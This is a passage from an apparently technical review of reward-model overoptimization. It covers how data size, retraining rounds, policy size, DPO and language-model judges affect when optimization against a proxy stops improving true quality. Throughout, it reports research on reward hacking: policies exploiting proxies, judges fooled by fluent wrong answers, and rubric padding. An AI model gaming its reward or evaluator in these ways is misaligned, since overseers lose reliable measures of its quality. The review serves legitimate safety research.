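The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M, but it is much less decisive between √log M and log M. For the smallest proxy the two are statistically indistinguishable, and with noisy labels log M fits slightly better. For the two larger proxies with clean labels, paired tests across the evaluation prompts favoured √log M.

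The range of M is too narrow to easily distinguish √log M from log M. Between 600 and 300,000, √log M rises from 2.53 to 3.55 while log M rises from 6.4 to 12.6, and the relationship between them is almost linear. Even if √log M were exactly right at the ten dataset sizes, a straight line in log M would still reach an R² of about 0.998. Their predictions differ clearly only far outside this range, where √log M predicts much smaller gains.

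In the noisy condition, labels were drawn at random with the Bradley-Terry probability, so pairs with similar rewards were often ranked in the wrong order. The noisy labels differed from the clean ones in 33.6% of cases, and the R² values fell to between 0.947 and 0.963. Aouad and colleagues suspect that the predicted trend needs more data to emerge cleanly when labels are noisy. This is consistent with their theorem, whose guarantee for noisy labels has a smaller constant at modest M.

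Judging by their spacing, about three of the ten datasets have 2,000 comparisons or fewer, so the results also bear on the 2,000-comparison threshold. With clean labels, a line in √log M fits all ten closely and shows little sign of the slow start that Gao and colleagues saw. That may be because the proxies in the newer experiment are far larger and better pretrained. A slow start is harder to rule out with noisy labels. If a hypothetical curve stayed flat over the first three datasets and then rose linearly, a straight line fitted to it would still have an R² of 0.96, about as high as the noisy fits.

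This experiment added comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, and the smallest dataset contained two prompts. A developer who instead collected more comparisons on the same prompts might gain less. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du et al., 2024) compared the two approaches on mathematics, training reward models on up to 11,000 questions with up to 40 solutions each. For a given number of training examples, adding questions helped more than adding solutions per question. The advantage was larger when the reward model chose among 64 answers than when it chose among 4, so variety in the prompts seems to matter more as selection gets stronger. However, those reward models learned to predict whether a solution was correct, which is easier to label than a preference.

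### What ten times the data buys

In the theory, the useful KL budget ends where the data becomes the constraint. Under the upper bound, this point is at about log(2pM) nats, and the construction reaches log(p√(2M)). Ten times the data adds log 10, or 2.3 nats, if the useful budget follows the upper bound, and half as much, about 1.2 nats, if it follows the construction. The unknown p doesn't affect these increases because it only adds a constant to each logarithm.

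Under best-of-n, an extra 1.2 nats corresponds to about three times as many draws, and an extra 2.3 nats to ten times as many. A developer who used best-of-100 with 10,000 comparisons could therefore raise n to between 300 and 1,000 with 100,000 comparisons. Reinforcement learning often runs to tens of nats or more, so an extra nat or two is a small extension, if the theory's figures apply there at all.

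The height of the peak also grows slowly with more data. Under the bare law, in which the gain is proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, raises the peak by about 40% (3.55/2.53 ≈ 1.4). Going from 10,000 to 200,000 raises it by 15%. Doubling the peak would require raising M to the fourth power, which means going from 600 comparisons to about 130 billion.

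The 40% figure depends on p, which represents how well comparisons for some prompts carry over to others. If only one answer in a hundred is admissible for a given prompt, the upper bound rises by 84% over the same range, because it starts from a much lower level. The fitted lines also have a free intercept, so fitting them tests the form of the growth, not the 40% figure.

A law for the peak's height isn't enough to determine its location, because the height also depends on alpha, which changed with the amount of data in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. In the best-of-n law from 2022, the peak's height is αd*/2, where d* is the square root of the KL divergence at the peak. If more data left alpha unchanged, a peak 40% higher would come at nearly twice the KL divergence. If more data also raised alpha by 20%, a peak of that height would come at only about 36% more KL divergence.

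Aouad and colleagues plot gold and proxy reward against n in their appendix for 0.6-billion-parameter proxies trained on 600, 4,800, 38,400 and 300,000 comparisons, with clean and noisy labels. These measurements are enough to study where the peak falls, but the paper reports only the peaks' heights and neither lists the KL divergence at which each curve peaks nor fits a law to it. The sweep stopped at 8 nats, and the largest dataset's peak is the most likely to lie beyond that limit. For that dataset, the theory puts the end of the useful budget between 6.7 and 13.3 nats when p is at its maximum of 1. If the sweep missed a peak, the recorded heights would be too low for the best-trained proxies.

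### A plateau in place of a fall

In the theory, the proxy scores each answer by its expected gold reward given the comparison data. Any policy's expected proxy reward therefore equals its expected gold reward, so optimizing the proxy harder never lowers the expected gold reward. Once the data becomes the constraint, the gold reward levels off.

When the data doesn't cover a kind of answer, the ideal proxy falls back on the average, but a trained reward model extrapolates and may give the answer a very high score. The theory thus explains why limited data caps the gain, but it doesn't model overoptimization, so it can't show whether more data makes the decline gentler or only postpones it. The experiment doesn't show this either, because the fits use only the best result for each proxy and exclude everything after it.

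Some of the theory's other simplifications seem to matter less. The gold rewards in the experiment weren't quite Gaussian. For four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the distributions all had a longer tail toward bad answers, yet the law still fitted well. A more serious simplification is that the theory treats the pool's answers as unrelated, so a comparison between two of them gives no information about a third that resembles one of them. Reward models are useful because they generalize in this way, and the theory represents all of this generalization with the single number p.

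The experiment didn't involve training a policy, either. Exponential tilting only redistributes probability among 8,192 existing answers, so its divergence on that pool can't exceed log 8,192, or about 9 nats. Reinforcement learning can diverge much further, producing answers that the starting policy would almost never write. Aouad and colleagues leave policy training and human preferences to future work.

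### Fresh comparisons between rounds

Retraining the proxy between rounds keeps its data relevant as the policy moves away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning law to predict what this should achieve. Suppose a run covers a total distance d, measured as the square root of KL divergence, in k rounds of d/k each. If every round follows the law from its own starting point, it earns (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). Adding up the k rounds gives

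R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining thus adds βd log k to the gold reward. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, so two rounds of distance 3 each leave the policy at distance 6 from where it began.

At the distance where a single round would peak, the gold reward without retraining is βd. With k rounds, the extra term multiplies this by 1 + log k, which is 1.69 for two rounds, 2.10 for three and 2.39 for four. If the total distance stays fixed, each further round helps less. If the policy may also go further, the formula puts the new peak at k times the distance and k times the height. Four rounds would quadruple the best achievable gold reward and put the peak at 16 times the KL divergence. The curve would keep its shape, as it does when the proxy grows.

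This can't continue forever, since enough rounds would bring unlimited reward. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail above some number of rounds, because the underlying law breaks down at very short distances. They also point out that retraining does not affect any losses that alpha already reflects.

Wolf and colleagues ran the closest test, though they did not fit the formula to their results. In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons for 1,000 prompts and trained the policy for 6,000 PPO steps. In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond a KL of about 200 nats and fell below zero. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high KL, whether the proxy was trained on all the comparisons so far, a sample of them or only the latest 1,000. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth.

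The assumption of constant coefficients fits the results poorly. When the researchers pooled all the comparisons and restarted the policy from its original state each time, the gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round, which looks like a falling beta in the law. Pooling also gave the best gold scores, especially between 50 and 200 nats.

Part of this gain comes from having more data. The pooled dataset grew from 1,000 comparisons to 4,000, crossing the threshold below which the 2022 proxies learned almost nothing. But proxies trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first-round proxy, which had the same amount of data. The source of the comparisons therefore matters as well as their number, and a law in M alone would not account for this.

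The assumption that distances add up applies when each round continues training the policy from the previous round, which was the worst approach Wolf and colleagues tried. The policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. By then, long training had also made its answers much less varied, so the optimizer had few different answers to learn from.

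This failure doesn't quite refute the formula, which divides one run into short rounds. Wolf and colleagues made every round a full-length run, and the first already went far past its peak. If one round of a given length ends below zero, the formula predicts that four such rounds will end four times as far below zero. Still, the formula does describe continuing from the last policy, and these experiments provide no evidence of the predicted gain in that case.

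Wolf and colleagues got better results by starting each round from a blend of the weights of the last round's starting and final policies. Gold scores rose steadily from round to round, especially with the larger proxies, but the runs that had overoptimized most strongly did not recover. Fresh comparisons seem to improve the next proxy without repairing a policy that an earlier proxy has already damaged. A developer who wants to continue from the last policy therefore has to stop each round in time, which again requires knowing roughly where the peak is.

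### Comparisons after every batch

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) took retraining much further. They trained a 9-billion-parameter policy and simulated human choices with a larger reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. For the baseline, they collected all comparisons from the starting policy before training. In another version, they retrained everything from scratch after every 25,600 comparisons. In the online versions, they updated both the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons.

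The best online version also chose which answers to compare. For each prompt, it generated 16 answers, used an ensemble of 100 small output networks to estimate the reward model's uncertainty about each possible pair, and requested a judgement on the most uncertain one. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched the result the baseline reached with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues expect the advantage to reach a factor of 1,000 at a million comparisons, but that figure comes from extending fitted curves well beyond the data.

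Even the tenfold gain shows how much the value of a preference comparison can vary. The bounds of Aouad and colleagues assume that the developer chooses pairs without knowing anything about the rewards, so they don't cover this kind of adaptive collection. If ten times the efficiency were equivalent to ten times the data, it would move the peak by the same 1.2 to 2.3 nats. The experiment can't test that because it reports how often the trained policy's answers beat the starting policy's, not how far the policy moved. The baseline's result also comes from its best saved checkpoint, so the experiment compares the height of the peak but not its location.

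In these experiments, online training with earlier methods improved the policy for a while, but then its performance collapsed, even though the reward model kept receiving new comparisons. A lower learning rate delayed the collapse but led to worse results than the final method. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to the signal that determines how strongly the optimizer reinforces each answer. Without the constant, training lowers the probability of the worse answer in a pair as strongly as it raises that of the better one. The constant shifts training slightly towards raising probabilities, without changing the rule for training the reward model. At least part of the collapse therefore seems to come from how the optimizer updates the policy, which more comparisons would not necessarily fix.

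## How policy size moves the peak

Developers often keep the same reward model when they move to a larger policy. In experiments with a fixed, separately trained reward model, using a larger policy hardly changes the KL divergence at which quality peaks, even though a larger policy might be expected to exploit the reward model's errors at a smaller divergence. Larger models do overoptimize less in direct preference training, but there a single network is both policy and reward model, so increasing its size enlarges both.

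### Two policies against the same proxy

Gao and colleagues optimized policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against a 12-million-parameter proxy, using both best-of-n and PPO. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less before peaking, most visibly under best-of-n. The two policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores, which the researchers treat as a sign of how far a policy exploits the proxy, was also almost the same for both. A repeat with a 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results, so the larger policy did not peak much earlier than the smaller one whether it was 500 times or twice the size of the proxy.

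Each policy's divergence is measured from its own starting point, so two policies at the same divergence may not give equally good answers. At n = 1,000, each policy returns roughly the top thousandth of its own answers by proxy score, and the larger policy's are probably better because its ordinary answers are better. If the peak stays at the same divergence, a developer who upgrades the policy can keep the same n.

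A limit on training steps would not carry over as well from one policy size to another. The 6-billion-parameter policy needed more PPO steps than the smaller one to reach the same KL divergence, so a step limit tuned on the small policy would stop the large one at a lower divergence.

"Almost the same" still allows a modest shift. Under the fitted reinforcement learning law, if the proxy score rises in proportion to d, the gap between proxy and gold can be identical only if both policies have the same beta. A smaller gain would then mean a smaller alpha and an earlier peak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that alpha/beta is 3 for the small policy and 2.8 for the large one. The large policy's peak gain is then 18% lower, and it comes at 37 nats instead of 55. But both curves stay within 3% of their maximum over that range, so with a little noise the peaks could easily appear to coincide. The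 experiment is therefore better evidence against a large shift than against a shift of this size.

### The policy as a prior

Gao and colleagues had thought that the larger policy might peak much earlier, or make better use of each training step. To explain why it did neither, they turn to a view of reinforcement learning as Bayesian inference, which they take from Korbak and colleagues (2022). With a KL penalty of strength λ, the ideal policy gives an answer y the probability

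π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp( r(y)/λ )

where π₀ is the starting policy and r is the proxy score. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the starting policy as the prior and the proxy score as the evidence. On this view, a larger starting policy is just a more accurate model of the human-written answers it learned from. It provides a better prior, but the evidence that updates it is the same.

If the proxy scores of the starting policy's answers are Gaussian with standard deviation s, this ideal policy gains s√(2K) for K nats, the theoretical limit from Aouad and colleagues. The formula does not include the number of parameters in the policy, but policy size can still matter indirectly by changing the spread of the scores or how accurate the proxy is on the policy's answers.

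Most of the 2022 runs had no KL penalty. In that set-up, adding one affected the gold score in the same way as stopping early, so Gao and colleagues treat the two as equivalent. They offer the explanation only as a hypothesis, and they warn that two policy sizes may be too few to reveal a trend. They also think none of their models was capable enough to actively manipulate the proxy, and that their laws might not hold for policies that can.

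### Later tests with a fixed reward model

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, ran a similar test at Google DeepMind. Their gold model had 11 billion parameters and compared two answers directly instead of scoring each one separately. They trained a 770-million-parameter proxy on its labels, then used the proxy to train policies with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. The policy generated two answers to each prompt, the proxy ranked them, and the algorithm raised the probability of the higher-ranked answer relative to the other. They measured quality as the share of comparisons in which the gold model preferred the policy's answer to that of a fixed baseline policy.

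The 770-million and 3-billion-parameter policies peaked at a similar KL divergence, and overoptimization occurred at both sizes. The larger policy generally had the higher peak, though the difference was less clear on one task. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding that larger policies gain less, because a policy that starts higher can gain less and still end up ahead. Tang and colleagues caution that divergences from different starting policies are not strictly comparable, and they also used smaller batches and fewer steps for the larger policies. Their experiment still supports the 2022 result, using a different model family, training algorithm and measure of quality.

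Hou and colleagues trained much larger policies, with 9 to 200 billion parameters, against fixed reward models. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on three reasoning benchmarks fell from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest. The gain also shrank with policy size when the reward model had 200 billion parameters. Hou and colleagues suspect that errors in the reward model add noise to training and prevent larger policies from benefiting.

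Larger policies may also gain less because they start with higher benchmark scores and have less room to improve, or because the same training recipe moves them a shorter distance, as it did in the 2022 experiment. Hou and colleagues measured benchmark gains, not the KL divergence at which quality peaks, so their results support the claim that larger policies gain less but can't show whether the peak moves. In their training runs, scores on most reasoning tasks levelled off while the reward kept rising, which is a weaker symptom of overoptimization than a decline.

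*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a language-model judge as the reward and found that wrongly awarded credit grew at a similar rate in policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

### Why one reward model can suit one policy and not another

The same reward model can give different policies different training signals. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) studies this through reward variance, which measures how widely the scores differ among the answers a policy is likely to write. A reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still have very low variance if it gives all the likely answers nearly the same score. The policy then improves very slowly.

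They prove a lower bound on the time expected reward takes to rise by a given amount. With everything else equal, the bound is proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so a variance a thousand times smaller makes the bound ten times longer.

The variance depends on what the policy writes, so the best reward model depends on the policy too. The proof uses two artificial reward models, each of which gives a high score to one particular good answer and the same low score to everything else. A policy that sometimes writes the answer favoured by the first reward model, but almost never the one favoured by the second, improves quickly with the first reward model and hardly at all with the second. The reverse is true for a policy that sometimes writes the second answer but almost never the first. This can happen even when both policies start with the same average quality.

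Razin and colleagues then tested four public reward models on policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families, with up to 3 billion parameters. They used a separate, high-quality reward model to measure true quality. The best reward model for improving true quality depended on the policy. One reward model had the highest variance for all the policies and produced the largest increase in its own score, but it was inaccurate, so true quality did not rise to match.

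These results measure the speed of improvement and do not locate the peak. They still call for caution when comparing policy sizes after a fixed number of steps, because a policy whose answers all receive similar scores may have moved less. This could also be why the 6-billion-parameter policy moved more slowly in the 2022 experiments, if its answers were more uniform in quality, but Gao and colleagues did not report the variance of its scores.

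The peak may depend on how accurately the proxy ranks the policy's own answers. Razin and colleagues trained several reward models for a 2.8-billion-parameter policy. The one trained only on answers from a public dataset correctly ranked 76.2% of pairs from that dataset, but only 58.7% of pairs of the policy's answers. Training only on the policy's answers raised accuracy on those answers to 66.0%. Reward models that did well on the dataset but badly on the policy's answers tended to cause overoptimization.

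A developer who replaces the policy without retraining the reward model could create the same mismatch, whether or not the new policy is larger. Gao and colleagues avoided much of this risk because their two policies came from one model family and learned from the same human-written answers. Their result is therefore less informative about upgrading to a new generation of models, where answer style may change along with parameter count.

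### When the policy is also the proxy

Direct preference training leaves out the separate reward model. The best-known method, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from the formula for the ideal policy given above and solves it for the reward:

r(y) = λ log( π(y)/π₀(y) ) + a constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't affect comparisons. Any policy therefore defines an implicit reward, which is high for answers that have become more probable than they were under the starting policy. DPO inserts this implicit reward into the usual loss for training a reward model on preference comparisons. The network that learns to predict the comparisons is the policy itself. A smaller λ lets it move further from its starting point. (Papers usually call this setting β, but it has nothing to do with the beta of the overoptimization curve.)

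Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They used seven values of λ and three objectives:

- DPO, whose loss keeps falling as the difference in implicit reward between the better and the worse answer grows.
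- IPO, which penalizes the squared distance between this difference and a fixed target.
- SLiC, which stops penalizing a pair once the difference reaches a set margin.

The researchers trained each model for one pass through the data and saved four intermediate versions of it. They then had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset for 256 held-out posts.

Across values of λ, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, and the reinforcement learning law from 2022 fitted the curves reasonably well. The 1-billion-parameter model overoptimized almost immediately. At the same settings, it performed worse than the larger models yet moved much further from its starting point. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was the least prone to overoptimization, and with IPO it showed little or none. With only 256 posts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage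 points, so differences between single runs are weak evidence, but the smallest model was weaker under all three objectives.

Most of the weakly regularized runs performed best within the first quarter of the pass, after about 23,000 comparisons, and then got worse as KL divergence grew. Repeated data can't explain the decline, because no comparison had yet come up twice. Within each model size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward was clearly related to the win rate.

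### What the comparisons leave undetermined

During reinforcement learning, a separate proxy reward model scores whatever the policy writes, including answers unlike any it was trained on. DPO with a fixed dataset doesn't score new answers. Rafailov and colleagues argue that the dataset's comparisons therefore leave the policy badly under-constrained.

Each comparison affects the loss only through the difference between the implicit rewards of its two answers. There are far more possible answers than comparisons. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a single post has about 10¹⁴¹ possible 30-token summaries. Many different policies can therefore fit the data equally well, and some give high probability to answers that nobody compared.

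The paper's smallest example has three possible answers and two contradictory comparisons. One judge prefers A to B and another prefers B to A. If A and B start out equally probable, any policy that keeps them equally probable minimizes the DPO loss. This includes a policy that gives A and B 50% each, and also one that gives them 1% each and the third answer 98%.

A single consistent comparison can have the same effect. In the invented example below, a judge prefers A to B and has never seen C. The loss is calculated with λ = 1.

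| | A | B | C | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.69 |
| Moves probability from B to A | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.29 |
| Moves probability from both to C | 4% | 0.4% | 95.6% | 0.10 |

The last policy has the lowest loss because A is now ten times as probable as B, even though the policy rarely generates either. If C is a bad answer, quality has collapsed. IPO sets a finite target for the ratio of A to B, which removes the incentive to keep raising it, but it doesn't determine the probability of C either.

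Rafailov and colleagues observed this in a small decision tree, where they could calculate the probability of every possible sequence. They trained a small network on three example sequences and then on one comparison. Under all three objectives, a substantial share of the probability moved to sequences absent from the data. Repeated DPO runs gave noticeably different results, as expected if the data do not determine a single solution.

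In language models, a fall in the probability of the preferred answers is not always harmful. In the summarization experiments, the win rate rose at first while these probabilities fell, and declined only later. Some movement towards answers outside the dataset seems necessary for improvement.

This argument explains how overoptimization can occur without a separate reward model, but not why it is worst in the smallest model. A larger network can represent more policies, so if anything the data constrain it less. The loss has many solutions, so something else must determine which one training finds. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that models with limited capacity rely more on simple features.

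As evidence, they measured how much of the variation in each model's implicit reward they could predict from answer length alone. The share was much higher for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the two larger ones. It was also higher at every size when the policy had stayed closer to its starting point. But length isn't the whole problem, because the 2.8-billion-parameter model still overoptimized when they added a correction for length to its training.

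### A larger policy with a larger proxy

In direct preference training, moving from 1 to 6.9 billion parameters enlarges both the policy and the proxy. Experiments with separate reward models found that a larger proxy moves the peak out when the policy is fixed, while a larger policy leaves the peak roughly where it was when the proxy is fixed. The improved proxy could therefore account for most of the 6.9-billion-parameter model's advantage, and the result gives no reason to think that a larger policy would be safer against an unchanged reward model. Some work with separate reward models has the same problem. Gao and colleagues note that Bai and colleagues at Anthropic increased the sizes of the policy and reward model together.

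An implicit reward model is also a worse proxy than its size suggests. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, separate preference models ranked about 70–90% of training pairs correctly, while policies of the same size reached at most about 70% when used as classifiers. The separate models had an advantage because they read both answers together. But *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) finds that implicit reward models generalize worse even when the explicit model scores answers one at a time and uses the same data, loss function and base model. It attributes the difference to implicit models relying more on superficial cues in the wording. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) also finds that implicit models are at a consistent disadvantage, in models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. The proxy in a 6.9-billion-parameter policy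 trained with DPO may therefore be no more robust than a much smaller separate reward model.

The learning rate is another possible confound, because Rafailov and colleagues used the same one for all three sizes. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters with many combinations of learning rate and regularization. Some combinations left a model worse than before DPO. A badly chosen learning rate can produce a decline that looks like an effect of size.

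The best learning rate rose between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters and then fell steadily up to 14 billion. If Pythia follows the same pattern, a shared learning rate would be more likely to be too high for the 6.9-billion-parameter model than for the 2.8-billion-parameter one, so it probably doesn't explain why the larger model did better. The 1-billion-parameter model's poor result is less certain to be an effect of size, because very small models may also need a lower rate.

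Making the policy larger does not seem to eliminate overoptimization. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained models of 7 and 35 billion parameters with similar objectives. They plotted each trained model's probability of beating GPT-3.5 Turbo against the likelihood it assigned to the dataset's preferred answers. A quadratic curve had a 24% lower error than a straight line for the smaller model and a 26% lower error for the larger one. This is modest evidence of a peak, since a quadratic always fits at least as well as a line, but the bend was about as strong in both models. The curves can't show whether the larger model had a larger peak budget because the horizontal axis is not KL divergence.

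A crossed experiment could separate the two effects in direct preference training. Researchers could use the implicit reward model from each trained network (1 and 6.9 billion parameters) to select answers from both starting policies by best-of-n. If the peak depended on which network scored the answers and not on which wrote them, the larger model's advantage would come from its role as a proxy.

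## Language-model judges as the reward

The proxies in the 2022 scaling laws were reward models that output a score. Developers can also ask a language model whether the policy's answer is good and use its verdict as the reward. Experiments with such judges mostly agree with the earlier ones about proxy size: policies exploit larger and more accurate judges later or to a lesser degree. The results for policy size vary. In one experiment, the largest policy passed its peak in less than half the training time of the next largest, while in others a larger policy made no consistent difference.

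### From a score to a verdict

An ordinary reward model needs preference comparisons to learn how to score answers. A language-model judge generates text, so a developer can describe the desired standard in a prompt instead, and fine-tuning on examples of good verdicts is optional. The judge can also reason in writing before it decides.

Training needs the judge's verdict as a number or a ranking. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, shows a judge a school mathematics problem with a proposed solution, asks whether the final answer is correct, and calculates the reward from the relative probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, ask for a score from 0 to 9 and average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward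 Models*, the judge picks the better of two stories. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives the judge a rubric, a list of criteria for each question, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria the judge counts as met.

All of these rewards except the choice between two stories have a maximum, unlike an ordinary reward model's score. Most of the policies that Liu and colleagues trained against judges without reasoning eventually scored the maximum of 9 on test prompts. By then the judge's scores no longer separated the policy's good answers from its bad ones.

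### Training steps instead of nats

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that generates several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The papers usually give the onset of exploitation in training steps, which can't be read as a KL budget because the distance a policy moves in one step depends on the learning rate, the number of answers and how much their scores differ. A step in Wang's experiments uses 64 answers, and a step in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* uses 384, so step 130 in one isn't comparable to step 130 in the other.

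The number of training steps per nat of KL divergence can change even within one set-up. In Wang's first runs, policies took 3 to 4.5 times as many steps to start exploiting a 7-billion-parameter judge as a 1.5-billion-parameter one, but the KL divergence at that point was only about 2.5 times as large. A developer who counted steps would overestimate how much extra optimization the larger judge allows.

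*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* plots quality against KL divergence but does not derive a budget from the plots, because the KL values came from old analysis files and the researchers could not fully reconstruct how the values had been processed. At least some are smoothed, and some are negative, which a true KL divergence cannot be.

### Larger and better judges

Liu and colleagues came closest to repeating the 2022 experiment with judges. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. They fine-tuned judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 answers that the gold judge had scored, then trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps. With judges that scored answers without reasoning first, the gold score rose and then fell. Larger judges generally delayed the fall and led to a higher peak, but every policy's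 gold score had fallen severely by the end of training. Adding a KL penalty did not prevent this.

This is fairly direct evidence that a larger judge only delays the decline. It does not show whether the curve also changes shape, because Liu and colleagues did not fit a formula to it and measured progress in training steps.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* includes judges much larger than the policy. The researchers fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on 21,000 pairs of short stories from Reddit, treating the story with more votes as the better one. They had it label a similar number of new pairs and used these to train judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. During training, the policy wrote two stories for each prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and online DPO updated the policy on the result.

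The researchers measured quality by having the gold judge compare stories from different points in training and converting the results into Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and judges that did not reason first, the best rating was 1,488 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1,549 with an 8-billion one and 1,719 with a 14-billion one, so increasing the judge's size still helped when it was already as large as the policy. The gold judge would prefer the best policy trained with the largest judge to the best trained with the smallest about 79% of the time.

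These ratings show how high the peak is but give little evidence of where it lies. The three best ratings came at steps 420, 460 and 430 of runs that lasted about 460 steps, so quality might have kept rising if training had continued. A test of different regularization strengths also suggests that the policies were not yet overoptimized, because the weakest setting, which lets the policy change the most, gave the highest gold rating.

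*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compares judges by accuracy instead of size. The gold standard was a panel of three frontier models from different companies. On medical questions, the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of criteria, and the strong judge, gpt-oss-120b, on 92%. Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the share of the judge's newly met criteria that all three panel models rejected. Over training, this share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.

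On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge peaked at step 350 and stayed close to that score.

With the strong judge, scores on this benchmark seem to have risen and then levelled off rather than fallen, although they could have declined after step 450. But this plateau depends on scoring answers against a rubric. When the three panel models compared answers without one, they preferred the untrained model's answers to those of the policy trained with the strong judge on 78% of prompts. Training had made the answers more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. Most of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, so even a judge that applied them perfectly would have penalized padding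 very little.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of weakening the judge. They trained a Gemini policy on difficult mathematics problems, with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. When they switched off the judge's reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words, the policy exploited it sooner.

### Exploitation without an earlier gain

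Wang measured the onset and depth of exploitation separately. Wang trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The judges were eight public models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, used without fine-tuning or access to the correct answers. The experiment covered 12 pairings of policy and judge, with two to four training runs each.

For each pairing, Wang first set a threshold at which the judge accepted 80% of the policy's correct answers. The judge also accepted some wrong answers at this threshold, and their share is its false-positive rate, FPR. If FPR₀ is the rate before training, the fooled fraction is

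h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

The fooled fraction is 0 when the judge accepts no more wrong answers than it did at the start, and 1 when it accepts all of them. For example, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge initially accepted 26.5% of the smaller policy's wrong answers. Its fooled fraction reached 0.3 when it accepted about 49% of them, and 0.5 when it accepted about 63%.

Wang defines onset as the first step at which the fooled fraction reaches a threshold, either 0.3 or 0.5, and stays there for two consecutive five-step windows. The final depth is the average fooled fraction over steps 101 to 150. Neither definition refers to a peak in quality, and no clear peak appeared, since accuracy on 200 held-out problems never rose detectably before exploitation took over. The largest average gain in any pairing was 3.7 percentage points, about the size of the sampling error. Accuracy stayed flat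 with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge but collapsed with the weakest judges, in one case from 33% to 2%.

These runs therefore don't show the usual pattern, in which performance rises and then falls. To test whether the judge caused the missing gain, Wang repeated the training with a reward for correct final answers. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the same recipe could have improved it. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, too little to distinguish from no gain, so the judge may not be the cause there.

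The accuracy figures above are for greedy answers, which the policy produces by choosing the most probable next token each time. Accuracy on the randomly sampled answers used in training did rise and then fall in 11 of the 12 pairings. Wang checked four of these pairings and found that the rise came mostly from the policy sampling its already most probable answers more often. Scoring only sampled answers could make this look like an improvement in ability. In 33 of 42 runs, the fooled fraction reached 0.3 before sampled accuracy peaked, so onset and peak differ even by this measure.

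The answers that fooled the judges were mostly fluent solutions with a mistake in them. One correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted it. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports a similar pattern when models learned from their own verdicts on GSM8K answers. The share of answers the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. A 14-billion-parameter judge that was not used in training accepted 77% of the 4-billion-parameter policy's wrong answers after training, up from 57% before.

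### Judge quality or the gap between judge and policy

How quickly a policy exploits a judge could depend on the judge alone, or on how capable the judge is compared with the policy. Kenton and colleagues describe reward hacking as a problem that "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". If the gap matters more, developers need a better judge every time they train a better policy, whereas they could keep a good judge for longer if its own quality matters more.

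Weakening a judge while keeping the policy fixed can't settle this, because it changes both the judge's quality and the gap. Wang varies both the judge and the policy. AUC measures judge quality as the probability that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The table shows results for the seven judges Wang paired with the smaller policy, and for the larger policy where available. Onset is the average step at which the fooled fraction reached 0.3.

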